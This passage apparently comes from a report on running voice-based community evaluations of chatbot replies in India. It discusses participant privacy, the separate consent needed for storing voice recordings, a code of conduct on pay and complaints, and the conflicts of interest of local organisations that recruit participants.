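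Unlike written answers, answers played aloud can be overheard. One organisation in the pilot said that people, especially women, often hide health worries from their families but feel comfortable asking a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project describes a question from a woman whose husband sometimes hits her, and who wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A project that asks women to judge replies to such questions should not play the replies through the speaker of a family phone. It could provide headphones and let women respond by pressing keys, keep such questions for private interviews, and let the listener switch to a harmless recording if somebody comes in.

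CLEAR Global warns that a voice recording can identify the speaker, which is especially dangerous in conflict zones. People should therefore be able to take part without leaving a recording. Agreeing to judge answers and agreeing to have one's voice stored are separate decisions, and the interviewer has to explain both aloud. Karya and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, have drawn up a code of conduct that covers fair pay, informed consent and handling complaints.

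Civil-society groups can make much of this easier. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Jhilmil*, which introduces the India pilot, presents them as the way to get meaningful input from communities. They know the local language, and people may trust them more than a stranger on the phone. But they have interests of their own. Of the 14 organisations consulted for the expansion, seven had already launched chatbots and two were building them. The interviews were unpaid, which favours groups with time to spare.

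Asking a local organisation to recruit participants is riskier than asking it for advice. A group that runs a clinic, for example, will tend to recruit its own patients, who may feel unable to refuse or may praise whatever the clinic seems to support. The group could instead help word the questions, explain the project in the village and handle complaints, while the survey team selects households at random and uses interviewers from outside the organisation.
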